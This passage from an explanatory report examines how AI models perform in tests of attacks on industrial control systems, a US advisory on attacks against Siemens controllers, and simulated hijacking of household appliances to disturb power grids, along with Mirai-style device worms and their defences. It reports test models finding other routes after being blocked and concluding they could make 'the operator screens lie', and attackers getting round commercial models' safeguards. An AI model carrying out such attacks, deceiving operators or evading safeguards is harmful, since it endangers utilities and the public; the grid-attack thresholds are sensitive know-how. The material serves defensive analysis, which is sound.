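The results depend on what Frenos counted as workable. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, which draws on a report by Axios, gives lower figures, putting the "full success" of the three most advanced models at 17.9 to 31.9 percent. If those are the same three models under a stricter standard, most of their workable plans had at least one gap. Frenos also gave the models the information they used for planning, which a real attacker would have to collect. The company stressed that the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

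*Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that leading models also did badly when the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, tested them on engineering questions that grid professionals should be able to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, but it is now more than a year old, so the result is a weak guide to what attackers can use today.

AI could help more by reading the drawings, maintenance logs and operating procedures that an intruder steals, which might take a person months. In Mexico, the GPT models were already turning stolen records into organised summaries, though the records held government data rather than details of pumping stations. If models can do the same with a refinery's documents, attackers would need much less time to study the plant, the stage that has best protected complex plants. None of the tests described here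 measured this ability, and a test that did would be more informative than another one on an office network.

### Causing an effect

In Booz Allen's last test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and movement limits, and moved it. In another test, a model altered the wrong version of the operators' display. When it saw that nothing had changed, it found the version the control room was using and took over the screen. It also discovered that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified, and concluded that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review rightly treats this last claim as the model's inference, since no operator was deceived about a real process.

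Protections close to the equipment helped somewhat. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another run a setting that reserved control for someone at the machine blocked a remote start of the motor. The models often found another method after being blocked. No reported result involved driving a process past its safe limits or defeating a separate safety system.

AISI also has an industrial range, "Cooling Tower," which involves a seven-step attack on a control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. The following month, a newer version of the same model became the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. As on AISI's other range at the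 time, nobody was defending the network.

Forescout, which sells security products for connected devices, tested a narrower skill by having Claude adapt an attack on one PLC to a different model from the same manufacturer. The work took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Claude wasted a lot of time on wrong ideas, and a researcher had to steer it back. Once the attack worked, Claude wrote further programs for the controller within minutes.

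TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* considers the method impractical for criminals because of the cost and the help that Claude needed. The cost is trivial for a gang that earns millions from ransoms. The researcher's help is the larger expense, but later models may need less of it. Even so, the experiment only showed control over a controller that had no industrial process attached.

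### The Siemens advisory

Many industrial controllers are connected directly to the internet, so attackers do not always have to start from an office network. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes a campaign in which attackers are looking for Siemens controllers with outdated software or poor protection and exploiting default or minimal logins. The attackers run scripts that resemble legitimate monitoring tools, and they can read and change a controller's data and program. The targeted product range includes controllers built for safety functions.

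The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring and practising so that they can cause disruption later. They report no damage and do not say how many controllers the attackers have reached. They list tampering with safety interlocks and emergency shutdowns only as a possible consequence.

It is uncertain how much of the tooling AI wrote. The agencies' summary calls the scripts "AI-generated", but elsewhere they write of "AI assistance" and "AI-assisted" development. A script that a model produces from a short request is very different from one that an experienced programmer finishes with a model's help. The agencies do not explain how they detected AI's involvement. In the press, Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* describes the scripts as AI-assisted, while the aggregator ThreatCluster calls them AI-generated.

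ThreatCluster also says that investigators suspect a link to Iran, but the advisory names no country or group. This case may have been confused with another that US agencies have been tracking separately. In that case, a group the agencies believe is tied to Iran has attacked controllers in American government facilities, water systems and energy companies since at least March.

### Was skill the barrier?

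The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA claim that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need, but they give no measurement. Their own account suggests that default passwords and exposed controllers had already made expertise unnecessary, since the Siemens campaign depends on both.

The group that US agencies have tracked since March exploits no flaw to get in, but connects to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's own configuration software, according to Help Net Security. The same article cites Cato Networks, a security company, which counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025. These requests reached 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. The attempts to change data all came from one machine. Sending a command to change a value takes hardly more skill than sending one to read it, so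 something other than a lack of skill must have held the other senders back. Many were perhaps only surveying devices, and some may not have known what a change would do.

At a small waterworks with an exposed controller, AI therefore saves the attacker an afternoon at most. It matters more at a plant behind a reasonably well-run office network, where the attacker has to get through several stages. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of taking over the office network, a 30 percent chance of crossing to the control network, a 10 percent chance of learning enough about the process and a 20 percent chance of getting past the protection, the whole attack has a 0.3 percent chance of success. If AI raises the first two chances to 90 and 60 percent, the total rises to about 1.1 percent, 3.6 times as high. Even certain success at the first two stages would raise it to only 2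 percent, because the chances at the last two stages are unchanged.

When attacks take fewer resources, attackers also make more attempts. If AI also led to ten times as many attempts, the expected number of successes in this example would be 36 times as high, without any progress on the hard stages. AI could therefore cause harm before it can work out how a refinery operates.

Access to capable models affects that number. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind the leading commercial ones. Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what they are doing or cut them off. The gap in Frenos's results suggests that open-weight models may take longer to catch up at planning industrial attacks. In the meantime, attackers can sometimes get past the safeguards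 on commercial models, as the Mexican attacker did while using Claude and GPT for weeks.

### Keeping the networks apart

The main defense is to separate the control network from the office network and the internet. Companies typically put a buffer zone between the control and office networks so that no office computer can connect directly to a controller. Where the office only needs readings, a one-way gateway is stronger. It has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side, so data can leave but no command can enter, however skilled the attacking AI system is. With such a gateway at Monterrey, even an attacker with a correct password could have reached only the utility's readings, not its controls.

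Networks are hard to keep separate in practice. In Chantilly, firewalls and network zones slowed the models or blocked some actions, but the models often found another route. The SCADA gateway alone undid much of the separation, because it had open connections to 14 devices and anyone who controlled it could reach them all. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also warn that contractors' remote access may make a plant's controllers reachable without the owner realising. An attacker who can test hundreds of connections with little effort is more likely to find one that the owner has forgotten.

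Some operators need remote access. At a rural utility, for example, one person may cover a dozen pumping stations and need to start a pump from home. The agencies advise such operators to require a second proof of identity for remote access and to let controllers accept programming only from approved workstations. These measures are weaker than a one-way link, but they would stop an intruder who has only a default password.

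Separation matters more because plants cannot update their software quickly. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised fixing vulnerabilities within hours. The American agencies tell PLC owners to try every update in a test environment before installing it, since a faulty one could stop production. Both are sensible, but an industrial operator cannot always do both, so the equipment has to be hard to reach until the update is installed. In their review of the research, Thapa and colleagues similarly favour limiting how far a failure can spread, rather than only fixing the AI models.

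### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same abilities to rehearse attacks. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, built a system called ALOHA that reconstructs an attack, adapts it to a particular site's equipment and runs it repeatedly to find gaps in the defences. In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, PNNL's researchers used ALOHA to prepare in three hours for an attack of more than 100 steps. PNNL says the reconstruction alone would typically take weeks. These results are PNNL's own account of its system, and the test did not include getting changes approved and installed at a real plant.

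AI may also shorten investigations. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, by the industrial security company Insane Cyber, claims that a frontier model made a solid first pass through a real investigation in ten minutes, while one of the company's best analysts took roughly 120 hours. The comparison favours the model because a first pass still needs checking. In a 2025 industrial security contest run by Dragos, with tasks such as analysing malicious software and network traffic, an AI system sold by Alias Robotics solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth. It led the human teams for a time around the seventh hour.

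Noticing an attack in progress seems to be harder for AI than carrying one out. Simbian, another security vendor, tested 11 language models on finding the traces of multi-step attacks in realistic records of computer activity, and none passed, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). Those were the models of April 2026, and later ones may do better. But the tasks differ, because an attacking model gets feedback whenever a step works or fails, while a defending one has to pick a few suspicious events out of many ordinary ones, and each false alarm takes up an operator's attention.

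One alternative is to mislead the attacker's AI. Booz Allen's new product plants false signals around a network to draw attacking agents away from important systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports the firm's claim that its coordinated defences cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent in its own tests. Attackers had presumably not yet had a chance to adapt to the product, and decoys usually work best while they are unfamiliar.

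Giving a defensive AI system control over equipment would create a new hazard. CISA and its partners warn that AI in a control network can bypass safety processes, and an AI defender that wrongly shuts a valve could interrupt the service it is meant to protect. It is safer for the AI to analyse copies of the network's records outside the plant and warn a person, who then has to act. At many small utilities this takes longer than 16 minutes, so the equipment's own protection still has to work until someone arrives.

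## Switching household appliances together to disturb a power grid

An attacker can try to disturb a power grid without entering any utility's network. Many water heaters, air conditioners and car chargers now connect to the internet, and someone who controlled enough of them could switch them all on in the same second. Researchers call this a load-altering attack, where "load" means demand for electricity. One-way gateways and buffer zones around a control room don't protect against it, because the appliances are in people's homes.

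Whether switching appliances together would cause a blackout depends on how many the attacker controls, where they are, and how well the grid's automatic protection works. Researchers have argued about this since 2018, relying almost entirely on simulations.

### Why supply has to match demand

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at every moment. Most large generators contain heavy rotors that all turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers suddenly use more power than the generators are producing, the extra energy comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When demand drops, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

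Inertia is the rotors' resistance to a change of speed. Heavy rotors slow down gradually, which gives the grid time to respond. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics and normally contribute little inertia, so a grid loses inertia as they replace older power stations. Britain's grid operator now aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules of energy in its rotating machines, down from 140 in 2022, according to *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025).

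A short formula gives the rate at which frequency first changes:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second, before any control system has reacted.
- f0 is the normal frequency.
- ΔP is supply minus demand, so it is negative when there is a shortage.
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is the energy in the rotors at normal speed divided by the generators' rated power, or the time for which the rotors alone could supply full output.
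- S is the total rated power of the generators that are running.

H × S is therefore the energy stored in the rotors. The factor of 2 appears because this energy is proportional to the square of the rotors' speed, so a rotor that slows by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of its energy.

Suppose an attacker switches on 200,000 water heaters that draw 5 kilowatts each, adding 1 gigawatt (GW) of demand. On a 50 Hz system with 30 GW of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency would start falling at 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 48.8 Hz, where Britain starts disconnecting customers automatically, in about six seconds. The rotors in this example store 120 gigajoules of energy. If they stored only 96 gigajoules, the frequency would start falling at 0.26 Hz per second.

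### What stops the fall

In primary control, each generator responds to the falling frequency within seconds by letting in more steam, water or gas. It adds power in proportion to the drop, so primary control stops the fall but leaves the frequency low. If the generators in the example together add 4 GW for every 1 Hz of drop, they make up the missing gigawatt at 49.75 Hz, and the frequency settles there after dipping somewhat lower. Secondary control, which works automatically across a whole area, then raises the generators' output targets over several minutes until the frequency is back at 50 Hz. If that isn't enough, operators call up more power manually.

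All of this depends on generators having spare capacity, known as reserve. If the generators in the example can add only 700 megawatts (MW), a 300 MW shortage remains and the frequency keeps falling, at roughly 0.06 Hz per second.

Relays then begin load shedding, which means disconnecting blocks of customers, chosen in advance to spare hospitals and similar services, until demand matches supply. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) used Texas settings in its simulations, under which relays cut 5 percent of demand at 59.3 Hz, 15 percent in total by 58.9 Hz and 25 percent by 58.3 Hz. The relays have to act before the generators' own protection does. Running too slowly can damage a generator, so it disconnects itself after two seconds at 58 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz, and each disconnection worsens the shortage.

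Load shedding leaves some customers without power to prevent a blackout of the whole grid, which operators might need days to restart.

### A 1 percent rise on the Polish grid

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) was among the first papers to simulate what a botnet, a set of compromised devices that one party commands together, could do with high-power appliances. It simulated the effect on frequency using a standard test grid with nine connection points and 315 MW of demand, far smaller than most national systems. When demand rose by 30 percent, the frequency fell so far that every generator disconnected, and the grid shut down in under ten seconds. That rise required 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. On the 30 GW system above, a 30 percent rise would require 1.8 million water heaters.

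A rise in demand of about 20 percent crossed the generators' limit only when the modeled grid had low inertia. An attack that fails one day could therefore work on another day when wind and solar supply more of the power.

"BlackIoT: IoT Botnet of High Wattage Devices Can Disrupt the Power Grid" describes a simulated attack on a detailed model of Poland's transmission grid at its summer peak in 2008. The attack raised demand by only 1 percent, or 210 MW, which is far too little to cause frequency problems. It would have required 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5 percent of Polish households. Operators can't send electricity down a chosen line, because it divides among the available lines according to their physical properties. A small rise in demand can therefore overload a line that was nearly full. When protection equipment disconnects that line, its power moves to other lines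 and may overload them too. In the simulation, this cascade ran for five rounds, took out 263 lines and cut off 86 percent of demand.

Soltan and colleagues also simulated the attack on the same country's grid at its summer 2004 peak. The 1 percent rise in demand disconnected one line, and nobody lost power. A 10 percent rise disconnected only 11 lines, but this cut off 46 percent of demand. More of the lines had been heavily loaded in 2008, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the results vary so much between two snapshots of one grid, they are weak evidence about grids in general.

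The researchers acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the controls that limit damage after a first failure, so the cascades might show only the worst case. They also pointed out that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes them poorly suited to causing a sudden shock. Another limitation they noted is that every device has to be on the target grid, so a heater in Brazil could not be used against Poland's. Mirai, a botnet of about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices, did not have this limitation because it could flood websites with traffic from anywhere in the world.

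### What protection changes

Huang and colleagues first repeated the frequency test on the same nine-point grid, using a 15 percent rise in demand. All the generators disconnected when there was no load shedding. When relays shed 15 percent of demand, every generator stayed on and no line remained overloaded. The comparison is convincing because only the protection differed.

They then modeled a real North American grid, whose operator required confidentiality, with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82 GW of demand. Raising demand by 1 percent, the equivalent of about 822,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 Hz and triggered no protections. After a 10 percent rise, relays disconnected 5 percent of demand within about three seconds, and no cascade followed. After a 30 percent rise, which would take about 24 million air conditioners, relays disconnected up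 to a quarter of demand, and parts of the grid began to run as separate islands at different frequencies. That would leave the grid more fragile, but the generators kept running.

The Polish result surprised them because operators have to run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, a rule called N-1. Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear reactors stop together, whereas 1 percent of its peak demand was about 700 MW. They think a grid that collapses after a 1 percent rise in demand was already failing to meet the N-1 rule.

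The two teams also treated overloaded lines very differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as its power exceeded its rated capacity. In practice, a moderate overload heats the line and makes it sag, and operators may tolerate this for a while in an emergency. Some lines in the North American model were over their rating before the attack began, so Soltan's rule would have removed them with no attacker present. Huang and colleagues did not start the timer on a line's protection until the current reached twice the line's limit. In their model, a line at 150 percent of its limit would stay in service indefinitely, although a sagging line can touch a tree and fail, as several did in Ohio before the North American blackout of 2003. Real grids presumably behave somewhere between the two assumptions, and closer to Huang's if they are well maintained.

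One of their tests also came closer to disconnecting generators than the paper's title suggests. The attacker raised demand, waited for load shedding, then cut demand by about twice as much. The frequency rose quickly and levelled off near 61.7 Hz. No generators disconnected, because they do so immediately only at 61.8 Hz, but the paper's settings also disconnect them after 30 seconds at or above 61.6 Hz, so the operator would have had half a minute to bring the frequency down.

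### Aiming at weak spots

In both studies the attacker mostly switched devices evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) examined an attacker who knew the state of the grid and used that knowledge to choose where and when to switch them. Cardenas had also worked on the 2019 reply, so he was partly testing the limits of his own earlier conclusion.

In a 39-point model of New England's grid, evenly spread attacks with up to 500,000 devices rarely caused a blackout, consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings. Attacks concentrated in a few neighbouring places succeeded far more often if the attacker chose the right ones. Only five or six of the 9,139 possible combinations of three places gave a reasonable chance of success, so a random choice would almost never work.

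Concentrating the attack in one area helps the attacker because long lines can't deliver enough power there, even though distant generators may have plenty to spare. Ordinary load shedding cuts demand fairly evenly across the grid, so much of the cut falls on places that had no shortage. Shekari and colleagues report that a modified shedding scheme lowers the attacker's success rate.

Two later sets of simulations on the same 39-point benchmark agree that location matters. In *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025), the grid could return to its normal frequency after a rise in demand of up to 16 percent spread over all areas. When a 10 percent rise was confined to one area, the grid stayed stable, but that area had too little reserve to restore the frequency fully. In the same team's *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation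 of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025), attacks at a single point failed in every scenario, and a one-off 20 percent rise at two of the most heavily loaded points did not destabilise the grid.

The 2022 paper therefore shows that protection can fail against a well-informed attacker, but not that such an attacker would often succeed on a real grid. A 39-point model has few routes for power to take, and a real attacker's information about the grid would be outdated or wrong in places. Failed attempts would also risk exposing the attack, because householders might notice appliances switching on or off unexpectedly and the operator might notice unexplained jumps in demand.

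### Paying for protection in advance

An operator can also prepare for these attacks. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019), by the team behind the Polish simulation, shows how to divide production among generators so that no attack up to a given size would overload a line. Operators normally choose the cheapest combination of generators that keeps the lines within their limits. The paper's method leaves extra room on the lines, which sometimes means running a more expensive power station in a better location.

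On the New England model, protecting against attacks that change demand at each location by up to 8 percent raised operating costs by at most 6 percent using a quick calculation, and by at most 2 percent using a slower one. For an operator that spends $5 billion a year on generation, 2 percent is $100 million. That is a lot to pay every year against an attack that may never come, although an operator could perhaps use the protection only on days when the lines are heavily loaded. Beyond some attack size above 9.6 percent, operators could no longer be sure of either preventing the overloads or clearing them afterwards.

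This approach covers every possible pattern of switching up to the chosen size, so the operator doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows. But the calculation uses a simplified model of the grid that leaves out voltage, which matters in the attacks that Shekari and colleagues later simulated. It also deals only with overloaded lines, so the operator still needs enough inertia and reserve to hold the frequency.

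### Great Britain's grid, with and without batteries

Batteries can respond to a shortage faster than any power station. Some of the batteries that Britain's grid operator pays to do this start within half a second and reach full power within one second. In the 30 GW example, the frequency would have dropped by only about 0.2 Hz by then.

Maksud and Lakshminarayana tested how much batteries help against this kind of attack, using the British grid operator's public model, which has 36 zones and about 40 GW of demand. They suddenly raised demand in the zone near London until the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Without batteries, this took an extra 1,027 MW, about 2.6 percent of national demand. With 500 MW of batteries, it took 1,541 MW, so each megawatt of battery allowed the grid to withstand roughly one more megawatt of attack.

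Without batteries, the frequency took 108 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz. A decline this slow suggests that the generators ran out of reserve, not that the initial drop was too fast for them. It also means that the number of appliances an attacker needs depends heavily on how much reserve the operator is holding at the time. At 48.8 Hz, the model shed 5 percent of demand and the frequency recovered. Many customers lost power, but the grid as a whole kept running.

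When the switching of the 1,541 MW was spread over five seconds in three steps, the frequency took 85 seconds to reach the limit instead of 28. The researchers suggest building delays into smart devices. Since 2022, regulations in Great Britain have required new home car chargers to include a random delay, by default up to ten minutes, mainly so that thousands of cars don't start charging at once when cheap night-time tariffs begin. An attacker who can rewrite a charger's software could remove the delay, but one who has only stolen a login to the company's app might not be able to.

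The model is limited because it is based on plans published in 2013, and Britain's grid has changed considerably since then. It can, however, be compared with a real event.

### Real shocks

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. An offshore wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators disconnected at almost the same time, and Britain lost nearly 1,900 MW of supply. The grid operator had about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, almost half of it in batteries. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and load shedding cut off about a million customers for up to 45 minutes. The simulated threshold of 1,541 MW is therefore roughly right, and the grid's protection behaved much as the models predict.

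In 2019, some small generators made the disturbance worse by disconnecting when the frequency changed quickly. They were set to do this because a rapid change can mean that a generator has lost its link to the grid. Britain has since been raising the threshold for disconnection from 0.125 Hz per second to 0.5, or to 1 in some places. The change of 0.21 Hz per second in the water heater example would have exceeded the old threshold.

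Demand can also drop suddenly. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. Nearby data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Many of their power systems counted the dips and, after several in quick succession, stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. This was a common-cause failure, since similar equipment at dozens of sites reacted to the same dips in the same way.

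The frequency rose by less than 0.05 Hz because Virginia belongs to an interconnection that supplies most of eastern North America. Operators had to lower the voltage, which had also risen, but customers kept their power. On the 30 GW system in the example, losing 1,500 MW of demand would have raised the frequency by about 0.3 Hz per second. The same loss is therefore minor on a very large grid but serious on an island grid such as Great Britain's. Data centres can cause this kind of load loss without an attack, and the growth of AI is adding more of them.

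Grid operators can also handle large surges that they expect. After the penalty shoot-out in the 1990 World Cup semi-final, British viewers put their kettles on and demand rose by 2,800 MW. The operator had generators ready, and the rise took minutes. A surge caused by an attacker would come without warning and rise faster.

Load shedding does not always prevent a blackout. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power after voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. Load shedding operated as designed but could not stop the collapse, and cutting demand tends to push voltage even higher. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The blackout does not show that hijacked appliances could cause a similar collapse, but it is a reason to doubt any simulation in which only frequency goes wrong.

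### Batteries, inverters and car chargers

The early studies concentrated on heaters and air conditioners, but a newer target is the equipment that now helps keep the grid stable. Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues (2025), in *From Balance to Breach*, describe batteries controlled by a cloud service. A meter sends the grid's frequency to the service over the internet, perhaps once a second, and the service tells each battery whether to charge or discharge. False readings or forged commands could make the batteries do the opposite of what the grid needs.

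Making batteries draw power when they should be supplying it would be worse than an attack on ordinary appliances. If batteries that should be supplying 500 MW draw 500 MW instead, the grid is 1,000 MW worse off. The same attack would also remove one of the protections that the British simulation relied on. A battery that measures the grid's frequency on site and responds by itself avoids much of this danger, as long as nobody can change its settings remotely.

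Solar panels need an inverter to convert their direct current to the grid's alternating current. Switching off 200,000 rooftop inverters supplying 5 kW each would remove 1 GW of supply, with the same initial effect on frequency as switching on the water heaters. This would work only in strong sunshine, but fewer rotating generators are running then and inertia tends to be low. Operators in continental Europe together hold 3 GW of primary reserve, which equals the full output of 600,000 such inverters.

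An attacker may not need to break into 600,000 devices separately, because manufacturers often keep a remote connection for updates and monitoring. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere during a commercial dispute with an American supplier, Sol-Ark. Owners reported that someone had disabled them remotely. The number affected is unclear and the grid was not harmed, but the case suggests that one company can have the means to switch off equipment in many homes.

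At 7 kW each, about 147,000 home car chargers would make up the 1,027 MW in the British simulation. That figure assumes that every charger is plugged into a car that is neither fully charged nor already charging. If only one charger in five meets those conditions, the attacker needs about 735,000. Water heaters have a similar limitation, since their thermostats stop them from heating water that is already hot. The device counts in most of these studies are therefore minimums.

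However, an attacker with a single login to a company that manages charging for a million cars would control enough load to disturb the grid. The UK plans to regulate the cyber security of organisations that control large loads, and Maksud and Lakshminarayana offer their thresholds as a guide to which organisations the regulation should cover.

### What AI would add

None of the simulated attacks depends on a language model. Power engineers already know how to calculate where to strike, and the attacks that adjust to the grid's live frequency use conventional control theory. AI could help someone without that training understand the research and run a simulator. Intruders have found this kind of process knowledge the hardest to acquire, but it is uncertain whether current models can supply it for a real grid.

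AI would probably help more with taking control of the devices. An attacker who can't break into one large operator has to compromise hundreds of thousands of heaters and chargers from many manufacturers, all in one region. Finding flaws in each product and adapting an attack from one to the next is laborious, and AI models have improved quickly at this sort of work.

AI could also cause a sudden swing in demand without any attacker. Some battery operators use machine learning to decide when to charge. If one program manages thousands of batteries and misjudges a price or a frequency reading, all of them will respond wrongly in the same second. A limit built into each battery on how quickly its power can change would protect the grid against this and against some attackers, but it would also make the battery slower to help in an emergency.

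The blackouts that Soltan and colleagues examined had ordinary causes, and the attacks in Ukraine that later researchers cite went through the grid companies' control systems rather than household appliances. A small trial of an appliance attack could easily pass unnoticed, because a grid operator sees only total demand, not which houses it comes from.

The French refrigerator attack of October 2026 used a similar method, changing the settings of high-power equipment at 700 sites in one night. Even if each site drew an extra 100 kW, which is a high guess, the total would have been 70 MW, less than a tenth of the amount needed to trigger load shedding in the British simulation.

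## Malicious software that spreads itself across devices

An attacker would need to take over at least 147,000 car chargers to reach the load-shedding threshold in the British grid simulation, which is too many to break into one at a time. The attacker would instead use a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. Each infected device can then search for the next. The most extreme scenarios from 2018 assumed a program that could infect almost every computerised system, but the largest device outbreaks so far have fallen far short of that.

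### How an outbreak grows

The simplest equation for an epidemic also describes a worm:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

- I is the number of infected devices.
- N is the number of devices the worm is able to infect.
- β (beta) is the number of new infections that each infected device causes per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still clean.
- dI/dt is the number of devices added per hour.

The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable devices that the worm has not yet reached. It starts close to 1, so growth is exponential at first. Later, most infection attempts reach devices that already carry the worm, and growth slows to zero as I approaches N.

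Suppose a worm starts on one of 600,000 vulnerable devices (N), and each infected device at first infects another every two hours on average (β = 0.5 per hour). The number of infected devices initially doubles every 83 minutes. The worm reaches about 128,000 devices after a day and practically all of them after two.

If half the owners had changed their passwords beforehand, N would be 300,000. If the worm looks for targets at random, β would also halve, to 0.25, because each attempt would be half as likely to find a vulnerable device. After a day the worm would have only about 400 devices. It would still infect nearly all 300,000 within three days if nobody stopped it, but defenders would have more time to respond.

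Faster repair can do the same job. If owners or internet providers clean each infected device after four hours on average, they remove a quarter of the infected devices per hour. Assuming that a cleaned device can catch the worm again, the equation becomes

dI/dt = 0.5I(1 − I/600,000) − 0.25I = 0.25I(1 − I/300,000)

which is exactly the equation for the smaller population. If they clean each device in less than two hours, removals outpace new infections from the start and the outbreak dies out.

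The equation closely fits the early spread of Mirai, the best-known device worm. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that Mirai doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours. At that rate, one infected device would become 65,536 after sixteen doublings, or just over 20 hours. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports a measured count of nearly 65,000 in the first 20 hours, after which the number levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

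### Spreading, commanding and destroying

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and infected mainly home routers and cameras. It spread by trying a fixed list of 64 factory logins. The infected devices formed a botnet, which the attackers controlled through their servers and used to flood targets with traffic. Infected cameras generally still worked as cameras.

On 21 October 2016, one of these floods hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's directory, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The attack came in three waves lasting about five and a half hours in total, during which many people in North America and Europe could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Those sites were still running, but browsers could not look up their addresses. Bursztein thinks the attackers' real dispute was with gaming companies, because the same botnet's other targets were all connected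 with games.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed the worm for seven months and put its peak at 600,000 infected devices. No single attacker controlled all of them. Mirai's author had published the code at the end of September, and the researchers identified 33 groups of command servers, whose operators were competing for the same cameras. The French hosting company OVH counted 145,000 devices in the attack on its network, which is a better guide to how many one party could direct at once.

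The jump from 300,000 to 600,000 probably came from a larger N. New variants could infect devices in other ways, including through a flaw in home routers. On 26 November, a faulty variant accidentally knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them, cutting off more households than most deliberate attacks have. Daniel Kaye, the British man who ran it, told a German court that he had only wanted to control the routers quietly.

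BrickerBot, which the security company Radware discovered in April 2017, logged in to poorly secured devices and wiped their storage, leaving many of them permanently useless. Its creator claimed to be protecting the internet by disabling devices before Mirai could infect them. On retiring in December 2017, the creator said BrickerBot had destroyed more than ten million devices, a number nobody has confirmed.

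A ruined device cannot infect others, so a worm that immediately destroys its hosts slows its own spread. An attacker who wanted the most damage would let the worm spread first, then command it to destroy the devices. An attack in October 2023 resembled that second stage. Malicious software disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to customers of one American internet provider within 72 hours, and the provider had to replace them. Researchers at the network company Lumen described the case in 2024 but could not establish how the software had got in. They noted that the provider served many rural areas, where people may have lost access to emergency services.

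### Why devices stay vulnerable

Many brands of device contain the same parts. After the Dyn attack, investigators traced many of the cameras and video recorders involved to one Chinese manufacturer, Hangzhou Xiongmai, whose parts other companies had built into products sold under their own names. A buyer who avoided one brand could easily have bought the same circuit board under another. Xiongmai recalled some models in the United States.

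Manufacturers keep using default passwords because doing so saves money. They can load identical software onto every unit, and their support desks can give every caller the same login. They also stop issuing updates long before a router or television wears out, and some never issue any.

Even where an update exists, somebody has to install it. Bursztein points out that people set these devices up and forget them. An infected camera still shows the front door, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything. The manufacturer has already been paid, and the internet provider doesn't own the camera. In 2016 most of the harm fell on Dyn and its customers, who had no say in how the devices were secured.

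### What device-security law requires

Since 29 April 2024, the UK's product-security regime has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected devices, so each device must have a unique password or one chosen by its owner. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law doesn't set a required length for that period, so a manufacturer can legally offer a short one if it discloses it.

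The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires more, but its main duties apply later, from 11 December 2027. Companies will then have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where practical, updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

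The password ban reduces N, and automatic updates speed up repair. Mirai's original list of logins would have been nearly useless against devices that met the UK rule. But the main duties in the EU law do not apply to a router that its maker put on the market in November 2027, unless the maker later modifies it substantially. That router may stay in use for ten years.

Neither law applies in Brazil, Colombia or Vietnam, which together had 41.5 percent of early Mirai infections. Manufacturers often sell the same model everywhere, so European rules may still improve some devices there. The laws will probably help more against an attack that needs local devices, such as switching many appliances on or off at once to disturb a grid.

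### Whether a model can copy itself

Mirai could do only what its author had programmed. A worm with a language model in it might examine an unfamiliar device and work out how to break into it. The worm would have to either carry the model with it or call one running elsewhere.

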